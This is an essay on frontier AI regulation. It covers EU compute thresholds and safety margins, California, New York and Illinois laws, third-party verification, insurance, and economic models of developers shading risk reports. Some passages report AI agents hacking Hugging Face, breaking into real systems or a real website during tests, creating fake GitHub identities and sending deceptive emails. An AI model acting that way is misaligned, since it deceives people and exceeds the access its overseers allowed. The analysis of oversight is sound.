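Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require developers to publish their safety policies and test results. The European Union's law presumes that the largest models need extra oversight, and the EU Code of Practice has developers add a safety margin to their own risk assessments. None of these laws has a regulator raise a developer's reported risk by a set amount.

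### The EU's presumption about large models

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations counts as posing *systemic risk*, roughly the risk of serious large-scale harm, unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would therefore need about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just over the threshold. The threshold covered every frontier model in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

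The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The European Commission's text of *Article 52* lets the developer include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception. For example, a company that used its computing power badly and ended up with a weak model might submit the model's poor test scores. If the Commission isn't convinced, the model counts as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, using other criteria. In that case the developer needs new reasons to ask for a reassessment and has to wait six months before asking. By then it may have replaced the model.

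This rebuttable presumption is easy to apply because it doesn't depend on the developer's opinion of its model. Developers also know early whether it will apply, since they allocate computing power before training starts, according to the preamble in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. But the presumption only adds duties for the developer, including assessing the model's risks, and the developer can still rate those risks as "low" even if the model is far above the threshold.

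### The safety margin in the Code of Practice

Developers can meet these duties by following the *Code of Practice* (2025) from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Commission draws on it when judging companies that don't sign, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*.

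A developer that signs must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. It also defines tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin", and may proceed only if it is.

The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and must allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that someone gets around the safeguards or switches them off, and that the assessment itself is wrong. For the last of these, the Code gives the examples of "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments".

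Those last words are the closest any of these rules comes to the British Treasury's uplifts, because they tell developers to consider how wrong similar assessments have been, which is the basis of a bias correction. A developer that took that instruction seriously would have to count mistakes like the gap in Anthropic's biology filters. But the Code does not specify a reference class or a way to turn past errors into a margin.

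The Code lets the developer decide how large the margin is. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks. With a margin of ten percentage points, it would apply stricter safeguards at 40%. The developer may also estimate a risk in words, such as "moderate", instead of numbers. It must describe its margins to the AI Office before releasing the model, so officials can see how much caution an assessment already contains. That would help them avoid adding a second margin by accident.

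OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one developer applies this. OpenAI says it incorporates "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether to accept a risk, but does not say how large they are. It also treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. This is sensible, but outsiders could not use it to predict how OpenAI would handle a borderline result. The framework is a public summary, so the version for the AI Office may be more precise.

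### How the EU can challenge a claim

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Officials who doubt a rating of "low" can therefore ask for the evidence or test the model themselves. They could probably also argue that a margin was too small to be "appropriate", but that would be easier if the AI Office had published a minimum.

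The AI Office has started enforcement by asking developers for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose law firm represents AI developers, described supervision before August as very cooperative. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

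The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff for this work when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Code saves them some effort by requiring developers to supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks.

Officials also depend on what developers choose to measure. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, but that nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. GovAI describes a similar problem with biological risks, where methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much that developers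 are difficult to compare. A uniform discount wouldn't solve this, because it would treat figures from demanding and easy tests alike.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's 2025 law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Before releasing a frontier model, developers must also publish a report that includes the results of their risk assessments. According to Brookings, they must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat.

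In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain the reasoning behind SB 53. Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence governments lack while leaving companies to design their own safety practices. The report supports this approach but says California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

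If California doubts a developer's claim, it can't raise the reported risk or block the model's release, because developers don't need approval to release a model. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, for example when a developer breaks its own framework. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state can therefore punish a developer if it can prove that the developer deliberately understated a risk, but it can do little if the developer was sincerely optimistic.

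An earlier version of the bill required independent audits starting in 2030. Legislators dropped that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly analysis. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects that, without mandatory outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

In one complaint, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, says that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but released its latest models without publishing them. This may have violated SB 53 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders can notice a missing document much more easily than a published risk estimate that is ten times too low.

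Penalising developers for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to keep those frameworks vague. OpenAI uses the same public framework for California and the EU, and it is hard to see how the company could violate its commitment to "appropriate safety margins".

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with California's. Illinois requires more verification. Under its law, which the governor signed in July 2026, developers must get an annual independent audit of their safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026).

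An auditor checking a company's practices could confirm that it ran every test it had promised without judging whether "very low" was the right risk rating. Timing may also be a problem, since a model released just after one audit could be in use for most of a year before the next.

### Developers that assume the worst about their own models

Some developers have adopted a stricter default than these laws require. If they can't show that a model is below a danger threshold, they treat it as if it were above it.

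In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, before it had determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required these safeguards if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic had ruled out the need for them for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It applied them to Opus 4 early, partly to test and refine them before they became necessary. It said it might remove or adjust them if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

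The safeguards included filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls, partly aimed at preventing theft of the model. The filters required moderately more computing and could occasionally block harmless questions. An unnecessary precaution therefore had much smaller drawbacks than keeping the model off the market.

OpenAI took a similar approach to hacking in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025). The company said it was planning "as though each new model could reach" its "High" level of cybersecurity capability. A model at this level can develop working attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. OpenAI cited its models' scores on hacking challenges, which had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November.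 This default allowed for what the next model might be able to do as well as errors in testing the current one.

The next level, "Critical", covers models that can carry out such attacks on many hardened systems without human help. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached it. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company tightened its security controls, began monitoring all the model's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI announced this a day after reaching its conclusion, on the basis of preliminary tests.

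A regulator could make this default compulsory by treating every model as belonging to the next higher tier until its developer rules that out. The regulator would not need a probability or a multiplier, and the developer would know which evidence would remove the presumption. The rule would resemble the extra safety factor for children in pesticide law.

The main difficulty is that developers currently define the tiers, choose the safeguards for each one and judge whether they have ruled a tier out. Anthropic has already rewritten its thresholds for new kinds of weapons. A compulsory version would need tiers that developers could not change alone. It might also become permanent if models became too capable for tests to rule a tier out.

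### Verification and its critics

The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed *independent verification organisations*. These private bodies would audit developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has already created a pilot programme in which the state may approve up to five such bodies. Their certificates would help developers in court but would not completely shield them from liability.

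California's SB 813 would set up a similar system, with the state certifying verifiers by 2028 (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). OpenAI endorsed the bill in September, when it had passed the legislature and was headed to the governor. Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier developers now largely set their own rules, and that independent verification should help replace this. OpenAI would prefer the federal government to require the assessments, so that assessors everywhere meet the same standards for qualifications, security and access.

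Another approach is to place evaluators inside the companies. Hungary has proposed this for the EU, and the European AI Office has organised a workshop on embedded evaluations. Embedded evaluators can see how a company uses models before release and may notice problems that never reach a written report. But they may become reluctant to criticise people they work with every day, so it matters who employs them and whether they can publish freely.

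Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included embedded evaluators in the legislation he outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), along with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This waiting period is the part most like a default adjustment, because it would apply even if the developer reported a low risk. It would give evaluators time to find mistakes without anyone having to estimate their size.

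OpenAI made a related internal change in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. This places the burden of proof on the teams that want to proceed, but OpenAI still conducts the review. A regulator would have as much reason to doubt an approved safety case as any other company claim, unless independent reviewers had examined it.

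The strongest objection to private verifiers is that, under most of these plans, developers would choose and pay the organisations that certify them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, argues that this gives verifiers a financial incentive that may conflict with high safety standards. A strict verifier could lose customers to a lenient one. Competition would improve verifiers' work, as supporters expect, only if developers preferred rigorous checks to easy ones.

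Verification can also be expensive. METR's inquiry into how an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used $400,000 worth of model output, and Stan reports that OpenAI provided the credits. This shows that an evaluator may be unable to investigate a company thoroughly without its help, though it doesn't show that the inquiry was biased. A public fund, or a fee that all developers paid to the regulator, would reduce this dependence.

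The Code of Practice requires signatories to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. But each developer still writes the criteria for selecting its evaluators.

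### Insurance as an outside estimate of risk

The same AI Frontiers essay proposes mandatory liability insurance as an alternative to auditors chosen by developers. An insurer that underestimates the risk has to pay out of its own capital.

Suppose the law requires $1 billion of cover, and a developer reports a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of an accident that would use up all of it. An insurer that believed this would expect to pay out $50,000 a year. If it thought the true chance was 1 in 2,000, it would expect to pay out $500,000 and would have to charge at least that much. In effect, the insurer would be multiplying the developer's estimate by its own factor of ten. It would have a reason not to exaggerate the risk, because a rival could undercut it, and it could lower the premium for a developer that produced good evidence.

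This works less well for rare disasters. If the true chance is 1 in 2,000 a year, an insurer could price the risk at 1 in 20,000 for two decades and have only a 1% chance of facing a claim. Its low premiums might win customers throughout that time. The limit on cover also means that an accident that did $100 billion of damage would cost the insurer no more than $1 billion, so the premium would not reflect most of the harm. Insurance is therefore more promising for accidents that are frequent enough to produce claims and small enough for insurers to cover.

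### Few developers state a risk limit

Better estimates would not settle how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk it would accept. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

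These scores measure what companies had written down by late 2025, and some companies may do more in practice. The scoring also involved judgement, and industries with decades of accident data are a demanding standard for a young field. But the low scores were partly avoidable, since a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

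Adjusting developers' risk estimates by default may change nothing if there is no stated limit on acceptable risk. OpenAI's framework counts an incident as severe if a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but it doesn't set a maximum probability for such an incident. If OpenAI reported a chance of 1 in 20,000 a year and a regulator raised it to 1 in 2,000, neither figure would clearly pass or fail. Similarly, a regulator could read a "low" rating as "moderate", but the developer could reply that moderate risk is acceptable. Several developers also measure risk relative to their competitors, so the risk they accept could rise across the industry without any of them breaking its own framework.

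A regulator could set the limit itself, as aviation authorities do. If nobody can estimate the probabilities well enough for that, it could use measurable thresholds instead. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing these thresholds, so that a model that reaches a set level on a test of dangerous ability must also have safeguards that reach a set level. For example, a developer whose model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks might have to show that its filters stop 99% of attempts to misuse it. The regulator could be more cautious by lowering the 40% or raising the 99%, and the developer would know before testing what it had to achieve.

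## How developers would respond to a default discount

A developer that knows the regulator will multiply its reported risk by ten can change what it reports, test less, keep the model in-house or sell it elsewhere. Nobody has tried such a rule on AI developers, so predictions rest mostly on economic theory, with some evidence from banks that reported less risk when a lower figure reduced the capital they had to hold.

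### A model of shading

Suppose a developer knows the true yearly risk from its system, and the regulator wants to approve systems with a risk of at most 1 in 10,000. The developer can understate the risk, but the further its report is from the truth, the more reason it has not to. It might have to work harder to make the false figure plausible, feel worse about lying, or face a larger fine. Reporting a risk of 1 in 10,000 as 1 in 100,000 understates it by one power of ten. Assume the developer would understate the risk by at most that much to get approval.

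With no adjustment, a developer whose system has a true risk of 1 in 1,000 can just manage to report 1 in 10,000, so the system passes at ten times the limit. If the regulator multiplies every reported risk by ten, developers have to report 1 in 100,000 or less to pass. Only those with true risks of 1 in 10,000 or less can manage that, so the systems that pass are exactly those within the regulator's limit.

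| Factor | Highest reported risk that passes | Highest true risk that passes with shading | Highest true risk that passes honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no adjustment) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

However, the discount means many safe developers must lie to win approval. A developer with a true risk of 1 in 25,000 is well under the limit, but the regulator treats its honest report as 1 in 2,500 and refuses it. To pass, the developer must claim 1 in 100,000, a quarter of the true figure. If the cost of understating risk rises with the square of the gap between the claimed and true risk, this lie costs the developer 36% of what approval is worth.

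*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) analyses a general version of this problem, with car makers that cheat on emissions tests as its main example. When cheating is expensive enough, the best test sets a standard stricter than the real one, and products that only just meet the real standard pass by falsifying their results.

A rule that makes honesty every developer's best policy may not be the regulator's best option. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) treats AI regulation as a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for such rules. By a standard result in that field, the revelation principle, these rules can often do as well as any other. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that this result fails when lying is possible but costly. A regulator that accepts honest reports of 1 in 10,000 also has to accept every unsafe developer who can afford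 to fake that figure.

Even the strictest reporting requirement can also fail to keep out unsafe systems. Suppose developers would understate risk by up to a factor of 1,000 to win approval, and the lowest risk they could report were 1 in a million. Even if the regulator required that figure from everyone, systems with a true risk of 1 in 1,000 would get through. In such cases, the best test approves some unacceptable products at random, with a probability just high enough that their makers don't bother to cheat. It is hard to imagine a safety regulator defending random approvals in public.

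The result for the factor of ten also depends on every developer being equally willing to understate its risk, and on the regulator knowing how willing they are. If one developer never lies and another will understate its risk by a factor of 100, the regulator refuses the honest one at a true risk of 1 in 25,000 and approves the other at 1 in 1,000. In the model, developers also know their true risk. A developer that sincerely believes its risk is a tenth of the real figure, and then understates it by another factor of ten, would pass with a true risk of 1 in 1,000.

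However, the model leaves out that the developer could also make its system safer. The developer at 1 in 25,000 could add safeguards that cut its risk to 1 in 100,000, and would do so if they cost less than shading. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), a stricter threshold reduces cheating by unqualified applicants and increases it among qualified ones, but both groups also make more real improvements when they can afford to.

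The burden on deserving applicants seems hard to avoid. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) proves for a broad class of costs that when an institution becomes more accurate by raising its threshold against gaming, people who deserve to pass have to spend more to pass. Its example is creditworthy Americans who open extra credit lines just to improve their scores. The paper recommends a threshold between one that ignores gaming and one that does everything possible to defeat it, which in the shading model would mean a factor between one and ten.

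### Decisions that vary with the risk

Many regulatory decisions are matters of degree. A regulator might, for example, require more safeguards when the adjusted risk is higher. Suppose each power of ten of adjusted risk adds $10 million to the developer's safeguard costs, and shading by *d* powers of ten costs the developer $5 million × *d*². The developer's net gain from shading, 10*d* − 5*d*² in millions of dollars, is largest at *d* = 1. If the regulator multiplies the reported risk by ten, safeguard costs rise by $10 million however much the developer shades, so the developer still chooses *d* = 1. The discount offsets this shading exactly, and the developer pays for the safeguards its true risk justifies. A developer that reports honestly pays $10 million more than its true risk justifies.

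If developers are charged in proportion to the risk the regulator assesses, multiplying their own risk estimates by a larger factor gives them more reason to understate those estimates. The multiplier on banks' capital requirements has the same effect.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a sender that wants to look better than it is and a receiver who adjusts her response by degrees. Senders almost always exaggerate in this model, but they don't fool the receiver on average because she allows for it. A sender that told the truth would look worse than it is, so each one exaggerates just to keep up, even though doing so hurts it. By this reasoning, an experienced regulator would discount developers' reports even without an official discount factor.

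Kartik also finds that senders cluster at the top of a scale that has a best possible message. Developers' verbal ratings have this problem because a company can't easily claim a risk below "very low". Developers with quite different risks may all use that phrase, and a regulator who raises every "very low" to "low" still can't tell them apart.

### When silence counts against the developer

A penalty default works only if developers respond to it by producing evidence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses boxes of apples to explain why they might. A seller who is not allowed to lie labels a box "at least six apples". Buyers can conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers who see no label assume that the box is empty.

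Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result and gave a regulated firm facing its regulator as one application. Suppose five AI developers have risks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in 100,000, and each can prove its figure for free. If the regulator assumes the average, 3, for any developer that stays silent, the developers at 1 and 2 will disclose. The remaining three average 4, so the developer at 3 will now disclose, and then the one at 4 will too. Only the developer at 5 has nothing to gain by disclosing, so the regulator can infer its risk from its silence.

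The regulator in this example doesn't need to know the right discount, but it must be able to check claims easily and must know that the developer has the evidence. Milgrom notes that a buyer in his model can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

The process stops early if verification is expensive. Suppose a developer must spend $1 million on extra safeguards for each 1 in 100,000 of risk the regulator assumes, and an outside review costs $1.2 million. The developers with risks of 1 and 2 in 100,000 still buy a review. The developer at 3 stays silent, because proving that its risk is below the assumed average of 4 would save it only $1 million. If the regulator assumed 5 for every silent developer, the developer at 3 would save $2 million and buy the review, but the one at 4 would save only $1 million and stay silent. The harsher assumption therefore produces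 more evidence, but it overstates the risk of the developer at 4.

More evidence is not always worth producing. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, concluded that free markets produce too much disclosure of product quality, and that governments should subsidise sales made without it. He warned that this may depend on his assumption that firms can't lie, which fits AI risk reports poorly. An AI catastrophe would also harm many people who never bought the product, so there is probably more reason to produce evidence about that risk.

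Disclosure also fails when outsiders can't tell whether the evidence exists, as Dye (1985) argued about company managers in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. Imagine ten developers, two at each of the five risk levels, and suppose that one of each pair has measured its risk. The five that haven't are silent because they have nothing to disclose, and their average risk is 3. The measured developers at levels 4 and 5 can stay silent too and pass as unmeasured. The average risk of these seven silent developers is 3.4, so a regulator who assumes that figure for all of them underestimates the risk of the two that are hiding results and overestimates the risk of the unmeasured developers at levels 1 to 3.

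Outsiders seldom know which tests an AI developer has run, and developers can easily exploit this doubt. A regulator can reduce it by publishing a list of required tests, so that a missing result counts against the developer whether or not the test was run.

A regulator may also have too little time to read everything. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can review only a few of the seller's many pieces of data. The seller shows the most favourable ones, and a sceptical buyer assumes that the rest are no more favourable than the weakest one shown. A small AI office that lets a developer choose which five of its fifty evaluations to submit should expect the five most favourable.

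All of this requires the regulator to be suspicious enough. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* describes a model in which investors interpret a company's silence too favourably, which weakens the pressure on companies to disclose. A default written into law would help, because officials would have to apply it even if they were inclined to give a familiar company the benefit of the doubt.

### Rewards for testing

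A flat discount gives developers no reward for better evidence. Suppose a developer estimates its risk at 1 in 20,000, and the limit is still 1 in 10,000. A thorough test has an 80% chance of lowering the estimate to 1 in 80,000 and a 20% chance of raising it to 1 in 5,000. The average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, is 1 in 20,000, so the developer's estimate is not biased. The table compares three rules for a developer that reports honestly.

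| Rule | Without the test | After a good result | After a bad result | Does testing help the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1 in 20,000: passes | 1 in 80,000: passes | 1 in 5,000: fails | No, it can only lose approval |
| Always multiply by 10 | 1 in 2,000: fails | 1 in 8,000: fails | 1 in 500: fails | No, it fails anyway |
| Multiply by 10, or by 2 after a reviewed test | 1 in 2,000: fails | 1 in 40,000: passes | 1 in 2,500: fails | Yes, it gains an 80% chance of approval |

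Only the reducible factor gives developers a reason to run the test. With no adjustment, a developer could also run the test in secret, hide a bad result and present the system as untested. That wouldn't help under the reducible factor, because untested systems fail too. Developers would still have a reason to repeat a test until they got a good result, so the reviewer needs a record of every attempt.

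The reducible factor also concentrates reviews where they could change the decision. Systems with reported risks of 1 in 100,000 or less pass without a review, and those above 1 in 20,000 fail even with one. Only developers whose systems fall in between gain from paying for a review. But the reduction has to depend on what the reviewer finds, or developers will look for the cheapest review that qualifies. The British Treasury faces a similar problem when project teams exaggerate how many risks they have dealt with.

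### Internal use, relocation and small developers

If the discount applies only to public release, a developer whose model is refused can still use it internally to write code or do research. Suppose internal use provides 40% of the model's value. Approval is then worth only the other 60%, and in the shading model with squared costs, the developer will understate the risk by a factor of about six instead of ten. The developer lies less, but internal use of the refused model still carries risks of sabotage and dangerously fast automated research. A discount meant to address those risks would have to cover internal use.

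A developer can also move abroad to avoid the discount, but this won't work if the rule covers every system sold in the regulator's market, as the EU's carbon levy covers imports. The developer can still withdraw from that market, which deprives people there of the product and may not protect them from a disaster that starts abroad. Il Foglio's *Everyone wants to control AI. But nobody really knows how* (2026) warns that overly rigid rules could cause the countries that adopt them to fall behind, and could favour dominant firms, which have the most resources to adapt.

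The concern about dominant firms is plausible because much of the cost of a review doesn't depend on sales. A $2 million review is 0.2% of revenue for a product that earns $1 billion, but 20% for one that earns $10 million. If a product would earn less than $2 million, the developer would do better to abandon it, however safe it is. Large companies may also find it cheaper to make a report look good. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) compares such advantages to paid test preparation, which lets richer applicants inflate their scores, so the same score means different things for different applicants.

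Exempting small developers would be risky, since a small company can release a dangerous model. It would be safer to exempt systems with limited capabilities, or to pay for reviews from a fee based on revenue.

### Taxes and mandatory testing when beliefs are private

Developers may also disagree with the regulator in good faith. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that is more optimistic than society about the harm its system could do to others. Only the developer knows how optimistic it is. The developer can first release the system to a limited group (beta testing), then release it to everyone or withdraw it.

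Making developers pay for the damage they cause would work if they and regulators agreed on how much damage to expect. Suppose a system would bring $50 million in benefits, and the regulator expects $100 million in damage but the developer expects $10 million. The developer expects to pay $10 million, so it releases a system that the regulator thinks should stay off the market. Limited liability makes this worse, because a company can't pay for damage beyond its means.

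The regulator could instead charge for expected damage in advance, using its own estimate. But an optimistic developer also expects good news from beta testing, so it wants to test on too many people. To correct for this, the regulator would have to tax optimists more, and developers would then pretend to be pessimistic and overstate the risk. In the shading model they understate it, so which way they misreport depends on how the regulator uses their reports.

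Guerreiro and colleagues find that mandatory testing followed by regulatory approval solves the problem. The regulator limits the number of people in the test and bases its final decision on the results. Every developer in the model wants a larger test than the regulator allows, so they all test up to the limit, and the regulator doesn't need to ask what they believe. Guerreiro and colleagues see Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a voluntary test of this kind.

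This is a good argument for getting new evidence instead of discounting an old opinion, but it works better for some dangers than for others. The model assumes that harm rises in proportion to the number of users, so a small test can do only a little damage. That is reasonable for fraud or misinformation, but less so for an AI that breaks into real computer systems during a test, as Anthropic's did. A limited release is also unlikely to reveal a 1-in-20,000 yearly chance of catastrophe. If a release can't be reversed, the best policy under the model is for the regulator to permit or forbid it based on its own estimate, so the regulator must still decide how far to trust the developer's figures.

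The policy advice has also changed as the model has developed. In December 2023, Guerreiro and colleagues found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough, and favoured mandatory testing combined with liability. The results of other models also depend on their assumptions. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) notes that weak safety regulation backfires in an earlier model, but not in the paper's own model, which includes competition between the firms that build on AI models.

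Competition may also affect what the regulator can learn. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 2024 model by Callander and Li in which firms know more than the regulator about a technology's effects. In that model, more competition makes it harder for the regulator to get reliable information from firms, so the regulator becomes less likely to approve beneficial innovations.

### Penalties for false statements

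A regulator could punish false reports instead of discounting all reports. In the shading model, this discourages lying without leading the regulator to refuse honest developers. Kartik's model gives a similar result, with reports coming close to the truth as the penalty for lying becomes very large.

Penalties would have to be large to deter developers from lying. Suppose approval is worth $100 million and the regulator catches one false report in ten. A fine of $1 million, California's maximum per violation, would add only $100,000 to the expected cost of lying. For the fine alone to deter lying, it would have to exceed $1 billion. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of global turnover exceeds that for companies with a turnover above about $33 billion.

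Smaller penalties can still reduce the discount that a regulator needs. If they made shading four times as costly, developers would shade by at most half a power of ten to get approval, and the regulator could discount their claims by a factor of about 3 instead of 10. Honest developers could then pass with risks up to about 1 in 32,000 instead of 1 in 100,000.

Unlike a discount, however, penalties do nothing about developers who are sincerely too optimistic. Lies about probabilities are also very hard to prove. If a company reports a risk of 1 in 100,000 and no accident happens, the true risk could easily have been 1 in 1,000. Even an accident wouldn't prove what the company believed beforehand.

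Factual statements, such as whether a filter was on or how many times the developer ran a test, are much easier to check than judgements about risk. A regulator could therefore penalise false statements of fact and apply the discount only to judgements. It could also require developers to sign a statement that they have reported every relevant test. An investigator could check this against the company's logs, making it harder for developers to hide bad results by claiming they never ran the test.

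## How large the adjustment should be, and whether that can be known

The British Treasury can base its uplifts on what finished projects cost. For catastrophic AI risk, a regulator has no outcomes to compare with developers' forecasts. It could still choose an adjustment, but the size would depend on judgements about how uncertain the forecasts are and which mistakes are worse.

### What a bias correction needs

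To correct for bias, a regulator needs many past forecasts of the same quantity and a record of what happened. A railway's budget can be compared with its final cost once the railway is built, but a forecast annual catastrophe risk of 1 in 20,000 is much harder to check. Suppose 20 AI systems each have that reported risk. If the reports are right, the chance of a year without a catastrophe is 99.9%. If the true risks are ten times higher, it is 99.0%. Such a year is almost equally likely in both cases, so it gives the regulator hardly any evidence about whether the reports understate the risk tenfold.

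Statisticians can calculate how long a clean record has to be to support a claim that an event is rare. If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so *n* trials without an event put a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the rate. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 clean trials. If a trial is one AI system in use for one year, 100 systems would have to run for 300 years without a catastrophe to meet that standard.

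Other fields face the same limit. Researchers at the RAND Corporation found that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), reached a similar conclusion about software that lives depend on. To show that a program meets aviation's standard of one failure in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it without failure for about 340,000 years.

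The upper bound is also a poor estimate of the actual risk. Drug companies use it for side effects that did not appear in their trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make such effects look more common than they are. If 20 AI systems run for a year without an incident, the upper bound on the yearly risk from each is about 14%. A regulator that treated this as the actual risk would have to ban all new systems.

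### Tests in place of catastrophes

Developers can send a model 30,000 dangerous requests in a day. If the model refuses them all and the requests are independent, developers can be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than 1 in 10,000 such requests. But the requests usually aren't independent, because testers write many variants of the same request, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. If each request has 25 variants and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, 30,000 requests are equivalent to about 8,800 independent ones by Kaur's formula. The upper bound on the compliance rate then rises to roughly 1 in 2,900.

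The test requests also have to resemble what people will ask. Kaur compared two popular test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The test sets may be closer to what attackers ask, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

Even a representative test measures only the rate of harmful answers. If attackers make 50,000 requests a year, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means five harmful answers a year. The regulator would still have to estimate the chance that one of them leads to a disaster.

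Skilled attackers can produce much more evidence per trial than a fixed set of prompts. Kaur imagines a team that gets past the safeguards of an unsafe model 90% of the time and those of a safe model 10% of the time. If the team fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. With fixed prompts, it might take about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much. But the regulator has to know both of the team's success rates, and measuring the rate for unsafe models requires a trial against a model known to be dangerous. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

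### Near misses and second opinions

Near misses happen often enough to be counted. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes models that created fake identities on the code-sharing platform GitHub and sent deceptive emails. In another test, OpenAI models that had internet access by mistake broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in the exercise.

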